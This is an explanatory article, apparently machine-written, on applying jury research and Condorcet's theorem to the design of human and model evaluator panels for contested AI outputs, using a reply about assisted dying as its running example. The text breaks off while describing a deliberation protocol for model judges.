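# Using jury research to design panels that judge contested AI outputs

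## Contested outputs, evaluator panels and the study of juries

In an evaluator panel, several people, language models or both judge an AI system's output, and a developer combines their judgments into one verdict or score. Trial juries, which are much older, also have several people consider the same material and use a rule to turn their separate opinions into a single result. Social scientists have studied juries systematically since 1953. The comparison matters most for contested outputs, which are AI responses that informed people judge differently because their values differ, not only because some of them err.

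### How developers collect judgments

Human raters, also called annotators or labelers, evaluate AI outputs. Their best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant method of fitting a language model to human preferences. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the method into four steps. First, raters rank alternative replies to a prompt. If several raters ranked the same replies, the developer then combines their rankings, for instance by majority. Next, the developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that can score any reply. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce replies with higher scores. The number of raters per item is usually small. MultiPref, a public set of 10,000 pairs of replies, has four, and HelpSteer2, a similar set, has three to five.

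Human rating is slow and expensive, so developers also use model judges, which are language models prompted or trained to evaluate another model's output. The judge receives the reply, a rating scale and perhaps some instructions and worked examples, and returns a score. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten such models with human raters, using ten raters per sentence for emotional tone and fifteen for toxicity. On average, the judges' scores differed from the human ones by only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. Toxicity was harder for both humans and models to rate. The human raters agreed less with one another about it (0.68 against 0.86 for emotional tone, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the model judges' scores depended more on the prompt's wording.

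Using several judges can offset the biases of a single model, which tends to favor the reply it sees first, the longer one, or one that it wrote itself. In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing one large model judge with a panel of smaller models from different model families. According to *Who judges the judges?* (2026), the panel tracked human judgments more closely than the large judge did, at a seventh of the cost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a now-common method of taking a majority vote and treating a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence and a 2–1 split as medium-confidence.

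That reading of a split makes sense when the dissenter has probably made a mistake, but disagreement often has other causes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual ratings behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and found diverging preferences in about 39% and 24% of the pairs, respectively. In the samples they checked by hand, factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt contributed to more than 75% of the disagreements. Reward models trained in the standard way nevertheless favored one reply about as decisively where raters had diverged as where they had agreed. Most of these disagreements are about taste, though, rather than moral questions such as euthanasia, so the figures do not measure the share of outputs that are contested on moral grounds.

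### Three things a panel can be asked for

A developer may want a panel to establish a fact, to estimate what a population thinks, or to make a decision that people will accept. Coyne draws nearly the same distinctions. Raters can supply evidence about a factual matter or about a community's views, or they can have some authority of their own to decide what the system does.

Whether a reply states Oregon law correctly does not depend on the panel, and a verdict that doesn't match the correct answer is an error. One lawyer may judge this better than twenty members of the public. Agreement among raters is a good sign that the verdict is correct, and a majority vote is defensible under the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about independent voters.

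If the question is what share of the public would find the reply acceptable, the error is the difference between the panel's estimate and the true share. A rater who honestly reports an unpopular opinion has not made a mistake, but the panel's estimate will be off if it includes too many or too few such raters. Coyne concludes that a developer with this aim should record percentages instead of a single winning label, and should not use agreement among raters as a test of quality, since a good sample of a divided public will disagree.

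Deciding whether the chatbot should be allowed to give the reply is a different task, in which people's judgments can count because of who they are. They are a random or representative part of the public, and the developer has handed them the decision. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". There is no answer key for marking its verdict wrong, although Coyne requires the verdict to be a reasonable reading of the value in question. The failures that can occur are mostly procedural, such as a skewed selection or a developer overruling a result it had promised to respect.

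Coyne also describes a role in which raters need not be independent, because they only apply the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to review. When training its early InstructGPT models, for example, OpenAI screened out applicants whose labels matched its researchers' less than 75% of the time. A developer that selects raters this way cannot also present their verdict as the public's.

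In practice, projects mix these aims. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sets of four replies to value-sensitive prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying OpenAI's written rules for model behavior, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. After internal review, OpenAI changed some of the rules, postponed other changes and rejected others. The participants thus provided evidence about opinion, but the company made the decisions. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later released the criteria that these participants had written and rated. Some of the criteria conflict directly. The condensed version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt and often reflects the group's dominant views.

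### The example: a reply about assisted dying

Suppose a seriously ill adult asks a chatbot about assisted dying. The chatbot explains where the practice is legal and under what conditions, describes it as a choice that some people in this position reasonably make, and suggests talking to a doctor and to family. All its factual statements are correct. Of the members of the public the reply affects, 60% find it acceptable and 40% do not, and both groups would keep their view on reflection.

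The 60/40 split is an assumption, but real opinion is similarly divided. Pew Research Center (2026) reported that 34% of Americans consider doctor-assisted death morally acceptable, 29% say it is not a moral issue and 35% call it morally wrong. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 49% called it acceptable and 45% wrong, according to the Miami Herald. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* describes a question about whether a practice is morally acceptable or morally wrong, without Pew's middle category, which probably explains part of the difference. Neither poll measures how people would judge the chatbot's reply, because someone who thinks assisted dying is wrong could still accept a chatbot describing it.

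The 60/40 split is irrelevant to a panel that checks the legal statements. For a panel that estimates opinion, 60% is the correct answer. If seven of its ten raters approve, its estimate is off by ten percentage points, and if it reports only "acceptable", it leaves out the other 40%. For a panel that decides, neither approval nor rejection is an error in itself. The question is whether the people on the losing side have reason to abide by the decision.

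Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the ambiguity of "error" into a formula. The usual model of a rating is

Y = μ + ε,

where μ is the one true label of the item and ε is everything that pushes a rater away from it, such as a hard item, a careless rater or a bad day. On this model the 40% are mistaken. The alternative gives each rater *i* a truth of their own about item *j*,

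μ<sub>ij</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>ij</sub>,

where μ<sub>j</sub> is the shared reading of the item and δ<sub>ij</sub> is the rater's stable difference in interpretation or values. A rater then errs only by giving a label that does not express their own considered view.

The standard used to define an error can reverse a finding. Chew and colleagues used 500 pairs of sentences that four raters had labeled according to whether one sentence follows from the other. Two months later, the same raters reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. When the consensus label was the standard, the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items than on other items. When each rater's own later verdict was the standard, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items, even though the raters and items were the same. The ninefold figure is partly an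 artifact, because the researchers used the pattern of labels itself to identify ambiguous items, and findings about logical inference may not apply to medical ethics.

### How a trial jury works

Jury selection varies by country and court, but researchers usually take the United States federal courts as their reference point. NACDL's *Jury Center*, a resource for American defense lawyers, describes how courts compile a list of eligible people from sources such as voter registration and driver's license records, then summon some of them. The judge, and often the lawyers, then question the candidates in a stage called voir dire. According to the United States District Court's *Handbook for Trial Jurors*, each side may make unlimited requests for the judge to excuse people who might be prejudiced, and may also remove a fixed number of candidates without giving a reason. A federal criminal jury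 has twelve members, plus alternates.

The jurors swear to decide "upon the law and the evidence". They hear opening statements, witnesses and closing arguments. They may not discuss the case, even among themselves, or look for information on their own until it is over. The judge tells them what the law is, and they determine the facts. In a criminal case they may not consider the sentence.

Jurors then deliberate in private under a foreperson, who must give everyone a fair chance to speak. Federal criminal verdicts must be unanimous, and so must civil ones unless the court instructs otherwise. Jurors must weigh each other's opinions and reach a verdict if they can, but nobody has to give up a view they are convinced is correct. Afterwards, they may refuse to discuss the case with anyone.

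Officially, a jury answers a question of fact. The public must also accept its verdict, and Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's view that people have reason to comply with juries both because they tend to reach correct verdicts and because their members are randomly selected. This limits what carries over to the assisted-dying reply, because a trial jury applies a standard supplied by law, whereas the 60% and the 40% disagree about the standard.

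### How researchers study juries

Systematic research began with the Chicago Jury Project at the University of Chicago. In 1955 its researchers taped several real deliberations, which caused a public outcry, and the federal government and most states then barred researchers from the jury room. Since then, researchers have mostly had to study deliberation indirectly. *Jury Decision Making*, a review by Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), is the main guide to their work. It covers 206 studies from 1955 to 1999 of juries that actually deliberated. Of these, 136 used mock juries, which deliberate on a simulated case in an experiment. The other 70 used real juries, and three of those combined several methods.

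| Method | Studies | What it can show | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mock juries | 136 | The effect of changing one factor while the rest stays fixed; the discussion itself | The case is simulated and nobody's liberty depends on the verdict |
| Court records | 40 | Real verdicts, often in reasonable numbers | Courts record few variables, and cases differ in many ways at once |
| Interviews or surveys of former jurors | 14 | What members of real juries say went on in the room | Memory is selective and jurors have their own biases |
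| Field studies and experiments | 13 | How real juries behave under actual court conditions | Courts must cooperate, samples tend to be small, and other factors often confuse the comparison |

Mock juries vary widely in realism. Most participants were students or local people eligible for jury service. Before 1985 they usually read a written summary of the case; later studies mostly used audio or video. The typical experiment allowed 30 minutes for deliberation, and at least one allowed only one minute. A field experiment in Arizona was at the other extreme because it used real juries. The state's supreme court permitted jurors to discuss the evidence during the trial and let researchers randomly choose which juries could do so.

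None of these methods can easily show whether a real jury was right, because usually nobody knows for certain what happened. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, who led the Chicago work on real trials, compared juries' verdicts with those the judges would have reached. In 3,500 trials, the two agreed 78% of the time; the jury was more lenient in 19% and more severe in 3%. Judges can also be wrong, so these figures measure only agreement. Much of jury research measures similar outcomes, such as conviction rates, deadlocks and shifts of opinion, so it offers only indirect help to a developer who wants to know how often a panel finds the correct answer.

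The coverage is also uneven. Devine and colleagues counted 110 studies of participants' characteristics, 63 of procedure, which includes jury size and voting rules, and only 34 of deliberation. Their review left out unpublished work, which may make effects look more consistent than they are if studies that found nothing were less likely to be published.

### Jurors and model judges

A developer can copy and reset a model judge, which no court can do with a juror. The developer can therefore put the same panel through the same case with and without discussion, or with a different voting rule, and nothing carries over between runs. The trade-off between control and realism in mock-jury research is much less severe here, since the developer can experiment on the same panel it will use. But copies of one model are not equivalent to additional jurors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*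 (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that polling one model repeatedly added little accuracy, because it tended to repeat its mistakes.

A developer can store each model judge's first ballot, its vote before any discussion, and hide it from the other judges. Kalven and Zeisel had to reconstruct first ballots from interviews with jurors after 225 trials.

The more serious difference is that models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, whereas jurors have led separate lives. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that nine leading models supplied about as much information as two independent votes. Something similar may hold for values. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MillStone*, asked models for their position on 107 debatable issues, and on 21 of them every model that took the full test chose one side at least 95% of the time. A panel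 of models could therefore approve the assisted-dying reply unanimously without revealing that 40% of the public objects. A model judge is also not a member of the public, which matters if the panel's authority is supposed to come from being a representative part of it.

Whoever sets up a panel to judge the reply must settle five design questions: how many members it has, how independent their errors should be, how many must agree for a verdict (the decision rule), whether they discuss the reply before the final vote, and which groups they come from and in what shares (the panel's composition). Federal criminal courts have settled three of these by requiring twelve jurors, discussion before the verdict, and unanimity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff note that no agreed standard exists for model judges.

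## The case for pooling independent votes

The simplest way to run an evaluator panel is to have each member judge the reply alone and then combine the votes with a formula. If the members' mistakes are unrelated, few will make the same mistake on the same item, so the correct votes will usually outnumber the wrong ones. Developers typically collect human ratings this way, and most model panels work the same way.

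American jurors discuss the case before they vote, but Schwartzberg points out in *Democracy, judgment, and juries* that jurors in some countries do not. She argues that whether jurors should deliberate depends on whether the trial already gives them everything they need. Modern courts exclude people with private knowledge of a case, which suggests that an outsider can judge it from the evidence alone. If that is true, talking to other jurors adds little information and may distort a sound judgment. A simple majority is then the natural decision rule, since a minority veto could block a verdict that is probably correct. Her argument is conceptual, and she does not measure how accurate such juries are. But the argument fits many evaluator panels well, because every member sees the same prompt, reply and instructions.

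### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the main mathematical argument for pooling votes in 1785. He assumed that there are two possible answers, one of which is correct, and that the majority decides. Each member votes correctly with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half. The votes are also independent, so learning that one member is right tells you nothing about whether another is. For an odd number of members *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

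P<sub>n</sub> = Σ C(n, k) p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n−k</sup>, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here *k* is the number of members who are right, C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* members from *n*, and the rest of the term is the probability of each combination. If three members are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time.

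| Each member is right | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% of the time | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 55% of the time | 57% | 59% | 62% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 32% | 27% |

As a panel grows, the share of independent votes that are correct settles near *p*, the chance that each member is right. If *p* is above one half, the majority of a large panel is almost certain to be right. If members are right only 40% of the time, adding more makes the majority less accurate, so nine do worse than three and a single member does best. Even raters who are competent in general can be wrong more often than right on a particular question. If a state has recently changed its assisted-dying law and most raters remember the old version, a larger panel will more reliably mark a correct reply as wrong.

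In *Jury theorems*, Spiekermann separates two conclusions people draw from results like Condorcet's: that larger groups are more reliable, and that huge groups are practically infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) defends versions of the reliability claim but rejects infallibility, mainly because real votes are not independent. Secret voting stops members from influencing each other, but they can still be wrong for the same reason, such as a misleading witness or a shared way of thinking. Human raters could share errors because of unclear instructions, and model judges could share them because of overlapping training data.

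A later version of the theorem allows for such common causes. It assumes that panel members do well on some items and badly on others that mislead nearly everyone, but that their accuracy exceeds 50% by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger panels are still more reliable under this assumption, but misleading evidence limits their accuracy. Suppose members are right 80% of the time on nine items out of ten and only 20% of the time on the tenth. A single member is right 74% of the time overall and a panel of nine is right 88% of the time, but no panel can exceed 90%, because large panels are almost always wrong about the misleading items.

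Pooling votes can also reduce accuracy when panel members differ in skill. Suppose a lawyer judges statements about Oregon law correctly 90% of the time, and two members of the public do so 60% of the time. A majority vote of the three is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than the lawyer alone. But if the developer can't tell which of them is the expert, the majority vote is still better than picking one at random, which would be right 70% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar defense of large groups, based on the fact that whoever designs a group often doesn't know how competent each member is.

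### When there is no fact to find

All of these results require a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. That assumption is harder to defend when the question is whether the assisted-dying reply is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that the existence of moral facts is controversial, but also that jury theorems don't need moral truths that hold independently of all human opinion. A standard that a society has already settled on is enough, as long as it doesn't depend on the size of the voting group or on how the group deliberates and votes. By the same reasoning, a developer's written policy could supply a standard. Whether the reply breaks a rule against encouraging a particular medical choice may have a correct answer even if people dispute the rule.

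The panel also needs a clear question, because pooling votes does not make errors cancel when the voters are answering different questions. Voters in a presidential election may be judging which candidate would best promote the public good, or which would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and a vote can be correct by one standard and wrong by the other. Similarly, a rater asked whether a reply is "acceptable" could be judging whether it follows the developer's policy, whether most users would mind it, or whether it is morally right.

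Condorcet's formula also works without assuming a moral fact, if we treat the panel as a random sample of a population. Then *p* is the share of the population that holds the majority view, and the panel succeeds if its own majority agrees with that view. In the 60/40 example, a random panel of five finds the reply acceptable 68% of the time and a panel of eleven 75% of the time. A developer who asks five random people will get the population's minority view about one time in three. A panel of five would match the majority 99% of the time if the public were split 90/10, but only 54% of the time at 52/48.

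The theorem's assumptions are much easier to meet under this reading. By definition, more than half of the population holds the majority view, so a randomly chosen member is more likely than not to hold it. Random selection also satisfies the independence assumption. Two panelists may have read the same newspaper, but if it shaped opinion generally, its influence is part of what the panel is trying to measure. In court, the same influence could lead two jurors to the wrong verdict.

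Selection can go wrong, because volunteers and paid raters are not a random sample, and so can reporting. If one member in ten misreads the reply and votes against their considered view, the expected approval rate falls from 60% to 58%, and a panel of five matches the majority 65% of the time instead of 68%.

Model judges are not a sample of the public, but we can ask how many randomly chosen people would represent public opinion equally well. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested this on three sets of questions about what follows from a text or best explains it. Many people had answered each question, so the researchers could compare the spread of the models' answers with the spread of the human ones, then calculate how many random human answers would give the same average squared error. All 32 models together were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the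 three sets. Adding more models with the same errors and correlations would never raise these figures above 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. The questions had little to do with values, so the numbers may differ for medical ethics, but a long list of model judges is clearly a poor substitute for a sample of the public.

### Replacing one large judge with several small ones

Panels of models became popular as a cheaper and less biased alternative to a single large judge. In early 2024, that judge was usually GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) replaced it with three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model judged alone, and a formula combined the results.

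Most of the tests used factual questions. A model answered each question with the help of retrieved documents. The judges compared its answer with a reference answer and marked it correct or incorrect, and the majority decided. Cohere's annotators did the same task, which gave the researchers human judgments for comparison. In a separate test, the judges compared models' replies to 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better reply. The three judges used a five-point scale and often had no clear majority, so the researchers averaged their scores.

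For the factual questions, the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>),

where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance. For Chatbot Arena, they used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if the order is identical.

| Judge | Natural Questions (κ) | TriviaQA (κ) | HotpotQA (κ) | Chatbot Arena (τ) |
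| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on everything in the table. It also beat each of its own members, except on HotpotQA, where Haiku did slightly better. Its scores were less skewed toward particular models. On harder questions that required several searches, the differences between the accuracy a judge assigned to each model and the accuracy humans assigned had a standard deviation of 2.2 for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the most uneven judge. On one of these datasets, each judge rated its own answers more generously than any other judge rated them.

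At the time, the panel cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. That made the panel seven to eight times cheaper, depending on the mix of input and output.

Some of the advantage came from GPT-4 being a surprisingly weak judge with this prompt. When Verga and colleagues told it not to "overthink", its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, about the same as GPT-3.5's but still below the panel's. On the factual questions, the panel also led its best member by only 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA. When Kohli tested nine newer models on other tasks, the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel, because the models often made the same mistakes and weaker ones could outvote the best.

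These results don't show how a panel would handle a contested output. The factual questions had reference answers, and the Chatbot Arena test compared overall rankings of models, so the panel could do well on that test without predicting how users would divide over any particular reply.

### Ways of combining the scores

A majority vote works for yes-or-no judgments. For numerical scores, the usual choices are the mean and the median, which is the middle score. The two can differ widely when an output is contested. Suppose ten raters score the assisted-dying reply from 1 to 5, and six give it a 5 while four give it a 1. The median is 5, the same as if all ten had given it a 5. The mean is 3.4, which reflects the low scores, but ten raters who all gave it a 3 or a 4 could produce the same mean. If the six had instead voted yes and the four no, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the mean would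 be 0.6, the share of raters who approved.

The mean's weakness is that faulty scores can distort it. If three judges would each give a reply a 4 for accuracy, but one returns a badly formatted answer that the software records as 0, the mean drops to 2.7 while the median stays at 4. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) found that 13 models failed in this way on average 0.6% of the time on one set of replies and 3.4% on a second, multilingual set, where the smallest model failed 33% of the time. Judges can also fail by giving nearly everything a top score.

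If judge *i* fails a fraction α<sub>i</sub> of the time and gives an average score of m<sub>i</sub> when it does, the expected mean of *N* judges is

y + (1/N) Σ α<sub>i</sub> (m<sub>i</sub> − y),

where *y* is the true score. A bigger panel dilutes the effect of one bad judge, but it doesn't help if every judge fails in the same way. If each judge returns 0 in place of a true score of 4 one time in ten, the mean will be 0.4 too low on average, whether there are three judges or thirty. And if the software accepts any number at all, there is no limit to how far even one judge can move the mean.

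RoPoLL replaces the mean with the geometric median, which for a single score is the ordinary median. When judges rate several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and accuracy, each judge's scores are a point in space, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The algorithm starts from the mean, gives less weight to the judges farthest from it, recalculates, and repeats until the result stops changing. This method can catch a judge whose scores look plausible one at a time but are odd in combination. With three judges, it takes two faulty ones to drag the result arbitrarily far.

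How much RoPoLL improves on the mean depends on the kind of fault. Acharya and colleagues replaced some of the judges' scores with artificial bad ones and measured how far the panel's combined score typically was from the reference score. When the bad scores could lie far outside the scale, the mean's error was up to about 540 times as large as RoPoLL's. A developer could prevent most of that error by rejecting impossible scores, so the test in which 30% of the scores were random extremes within the scale is more informative. In that test, a panel of three small models had an error of about 1.45 with the mean and 1.18 with RoPoLL, which is 19% lower. With no artificial faults, RoPoLL's error was at most 6.4% larger than the mean's, and usually less than 1% larger. The mean was also slightly better when the added errors were scattered evenly around the true score.

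For a panel that checks facts, the median or RoPoLL therefore guards against a broken judge with little downside. On a contested output, both methods are a problem because they limit the influence of any judge who is far from the rest, and they cannot distinguish a broken judge from one who disagrees. Neither method corrects a bias that all the judges share. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three leading models independently scored diagnoses by other models. The researchers used the mean because the judges agreed so closely that the median had no clear advantage. But the panel was consistently stricter than human experts, and the researchers had to correct for this using 300 scores from expert panels.

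A panel can also give more reliable judges more weight. In the earlier example of the lawyer and two lay members, letting the lawyer outvote the other two would restore accuracy to 90%. But estimating reliability requires some items with known answers, and weights help less when the judges all make the same mistakes. In Kohli's tests, standard weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of comparable independent judges, even when the methods could use the correct answers.

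A judge that is reliable on short texts may be poor on long ones, so fixed weights can also miss differences between items. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Jury-on-Demand, a system that chooses judges for each item from a pool of ten models. For every judge and type of task, the researchers trained a small statistical model on human experts' scores. It uses features of the text, such as length, readability and topic, to predict how likely the judge's score is to be close to the experts'. The system then selects the judges with the highest predictions and averages their scores, weighting each by its predicted reliability.

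In one test, judges scored whether an answer was supported by the documents it was based on. Jury-on-Demand's scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.68 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.58 for the plain average of all ten judges and 0.63 for the best single judge. Fixed weights learned from the same kind of human scores reached 0.65, achieving most of the improvement over the plain average. On completeness, however, fixed weights did worse than the plain average on all three datasets, while Jury-on-Demand did better on all three.

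Part of the gain came from avoiding judges on the kinds of answers they judged poorly. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, too often rated long answers as fully supported, and the system rarely chose it for them. But long answers were harder for every judge, and the panel was also less accurate on them. The system also needs human scores for training, and what it learned carried over only partly to new subject areas.

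For a contested output, "reliable" would mean agreeing with whoever supplied those scores. If the public were split 60/40 over assisted dying and the developer trained the system on majority verdicts, it would learn to favor judges that side with the 60%. The panel would then look more accurate because it no longer reflected the views of the other 40%.

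## The case for discussion before a verdict

A vote records that a rater objects to a reply, but not why. Suppose three raters reject the reply about assisted dying. The first misread a sentence and thinks the chatbot recommended an assisted death. The second is a hospice nurse who has seen patients change their minds once their pain was under control, and she thinks the reply should have mentioned this. The third believes that helping someone to die is always wrong. A formula that pools votes counts three identical objections. If the raters have to explain themselves, the rest of the panel can correct the first, learn from the second and find out where they disagree with the third.

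Supporters of discussion expect it to spread information that only some panel members have and to expose mistakes that a private vote would hide. Discussion also leaves a record of reasons, which a developer can check against the reply. People who dislike the verdict can see what the panel considered.

### When discussion adds something

Schwartzberg points out that Condorcet's theorem leaves out deliberation, so it can't account for any of this. Her case against discussion applies to jurors who know only what they heard in court. She sees more value in discussion when jurors bring their own knowledge. These jurors, whom she calls "situated", may know the people involved, local rumors about the case, or the place where it happened. She cites the trial of the police officers who shot Amadou Diallo, which a court moved from the Bronx to Albany. Jurors from the Bronx might have questioned the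 officers' account of how dangerous the neighborhood was, but jurors from Albany had little basis for doing so.

Discussion lets situated jurors share what they know and lets the other jurors challenge it. It can still do harm, since a rumor may seem more credible when several people repeat it, and a jury of similar people may reinforce a prejudice they all hold. For other jurors, Schwartzberg would favor discussion only if it greatly improved their understanding of the evidence. This is partly because men, highly educated people and people in high-status jobs tend to dominate deliberations, whereas a vote counts everyone equally.

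Evaluator panel members usually see the same material, but on a contested output they also draw on what they know about illness, disability, medicine or religion. The hospice nurse is a situated juror in this sense, and the other members will not learn what she knows unless the panel talks. Model judges may have much less of this knowledge to exchange, though they could still catch each other's errors. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that language models neither start with nor develop the differences in perspective that make deliberation valuable, and that they tend to drift toward a baseline view as they talk.

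### Evidence-driven and verdict-driven deliberation

*The Journey vs. The Destination* (2023), an article by the American law firm Proskauer, describes two styles of jury deliberation. In an evidence-driven deliberation, jurors go through the evidence together, work out what they think happened, and might not vote until the end. In a verdict-driven one, they vote first and then argue about which verdict to accept. Juries may use the verdict-driven style in up to half of cases. Voting first makes jurors commit to a side early and splits the jury into camps, which can discourage open debate. Going through the evidence first gives jurors with minority views a better chance of finding others who share some of their doubts. Juries tend to wait longer before the first vote when the trial was long, and a unanimity rule also seems to encourage the evidence-driven style.

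An evidence-driven panel would start with the assisted-dying reply. Members might ask what a seriously ill person would take from the sentence about a choice that some people reasonably make, or what the developer's policy requires. A verdict-driven panel would announce that six members accept the reply and four reject it, then ask each side to defend its position. Collecting first ballots privately would preserve the evidence-driven style and still let the developer measure whether discussion changed any votes. The comparison between the two styles comes from courts, so the benefits of the evidence-driven style may not carry over to people judging a chatbot's reply.

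### When human raters discuss their labels

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) tested discussion on two labeling tasks with 316 online workers. In the subjective task, workers decided whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic. In the factual task, they decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Official guidelines supplied the correct answer for 25 of these sentences.

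Workers first labeled the texts alone. The researchers then put them into text chats of three, with one member disagreeing with the other two. In each of two rounds, everyone had to write at least one comment about each disputed case. Then, without seeing the others' new choices, each worker chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable". Some people dropped out, which left about a third of the 308 groups in the analysis with one member on each side.

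On the factual task, workers labeled more accurately after discussion than before. Two smaller groups could reconsider their labels without discussion. One group, of 26 people, first saw who agreed and disagreed with them, while the other, of 24, received no new information. Neither group improved detectably, and the workers who had talked did better than both. This suggests that the explanations given in discussion, rather than the vote counts, improved accuracy, although a modest effect could easily go undetected in groups this small.

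The researchers could not score accuracy on the sarcasm task, but they could see which disputes ended in agreement. Disputes over sarcasm ended in agreement about as often as factual ones. The reasons workers gave for a dispute mattered more. When all members of a group called the case a matter of personal taste, the odds of agreement were about a ninth of what they were when nobody did. Agreement was also less likely when workers cited unclear definitions or contradictory evidence. However, workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case a matter of taste because they had failed to agree.

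Groups split two against one were about as likely to stay divided or adopt the dissenter's label as to settle on the majority's. In trials, by contrast, the side with more votes before deliberation wins about 90% of the time, according to Proskauer. The workers did not have to reach a joint verdict, which probably made it easier to hold out. But the offer of an extra 50 cents whenever the whole group chose the correct answer gave them a reason to agree.

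Groups were more likely to agree, and to agree on the correct answer, when one member wrote much more than the others. This doesn't fit well with the idea that back-and-forth argument corrects mistakes. Perhaps one person had often spotted the decisive detail and only needed to point it out.

Projects also use discussion to label toxic content. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators labeled samples alone, then reviewed the majority labels and flagged any they disputed. The person who flagged a label explained why, and the group discussed it. They usually reached agreement, and recorded "No consensus" when they didn't. They used a separate label, "Cannot say", when everyone agreed that the sample lacked the context needed to judge it. The project did not test whether discussion improved the labels. Separating the two labels would still be useful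 for contested outputs, since more context can settle a "Cannot say" case but may not help with a "No consensus" one.

Researchers can measure whether a panel treats similar cases alike even without an answer key. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) brought the same online juries back for similar cases under new pseudonyms, so members did not realize they had deliberated together before. The juries were as consistent as individuals. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the experiment had 1,403 participants and that juries decided consistently about 63% of the time, compared with 46% for pooled votes without discussion. That higher consistency is useful to a developer who wants similar replies to get similar verdicts. But Hu and colleagues found that some of the consistency arose because discussion hardened the initial majority's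 opinion.

People can also benefit from an argument they only watch. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological topics, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Human judges picked the true statement 41% of the time before reading the debate and 58% afterwards. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one answer and the judge could question it, so opposing arguments seem to matter. The most accurate way to combine several human judges was a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. A panel may therefore get much of the benefit of argument by hearing both sides and then voting, without a discussion among its members.

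### Discussion among model judges

ChatEval, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early system in which model judges discussed the quality of a reply before judging it. The judges were several copies of one model with different roles, such as a critic or a member of the public. Their verdicts matched human ones somewhat more closely than those of the same model judging alone, but the benefit disappeared when all the copies had the same role.

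Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, gave panels of newer models the harder task of finding the faulty steps in long solutions to mathematics problems. Each model first read the solution alone and listed the errors it saw. For each error, it gave the step, an explanation, a severity rating, and a quotation as evidence.

The panel then combines the lists in one of two ways. In consolidation, a single model reads the solution and all the lists, checks them, and writes a merged version. In deliberation, the judges discuss the errors under a moderator, which is also a model:

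1. The moderator picks a judge, usually one involved in an open dispute, and asks it to clarify a point and then defend or concede it.
2. The judge rereads the solution and responds. It can agree, object with evidence, concede, or raise a new error.
3. The moderator updates a summary of who accepts what. It ends the discussion when everyone agrees, when a full round brings no new argument, or when the judges start repeating themselves.
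4. The final list contains the errors that a majority endorsed and those that nobody contested. The moderator also records dissenting views.

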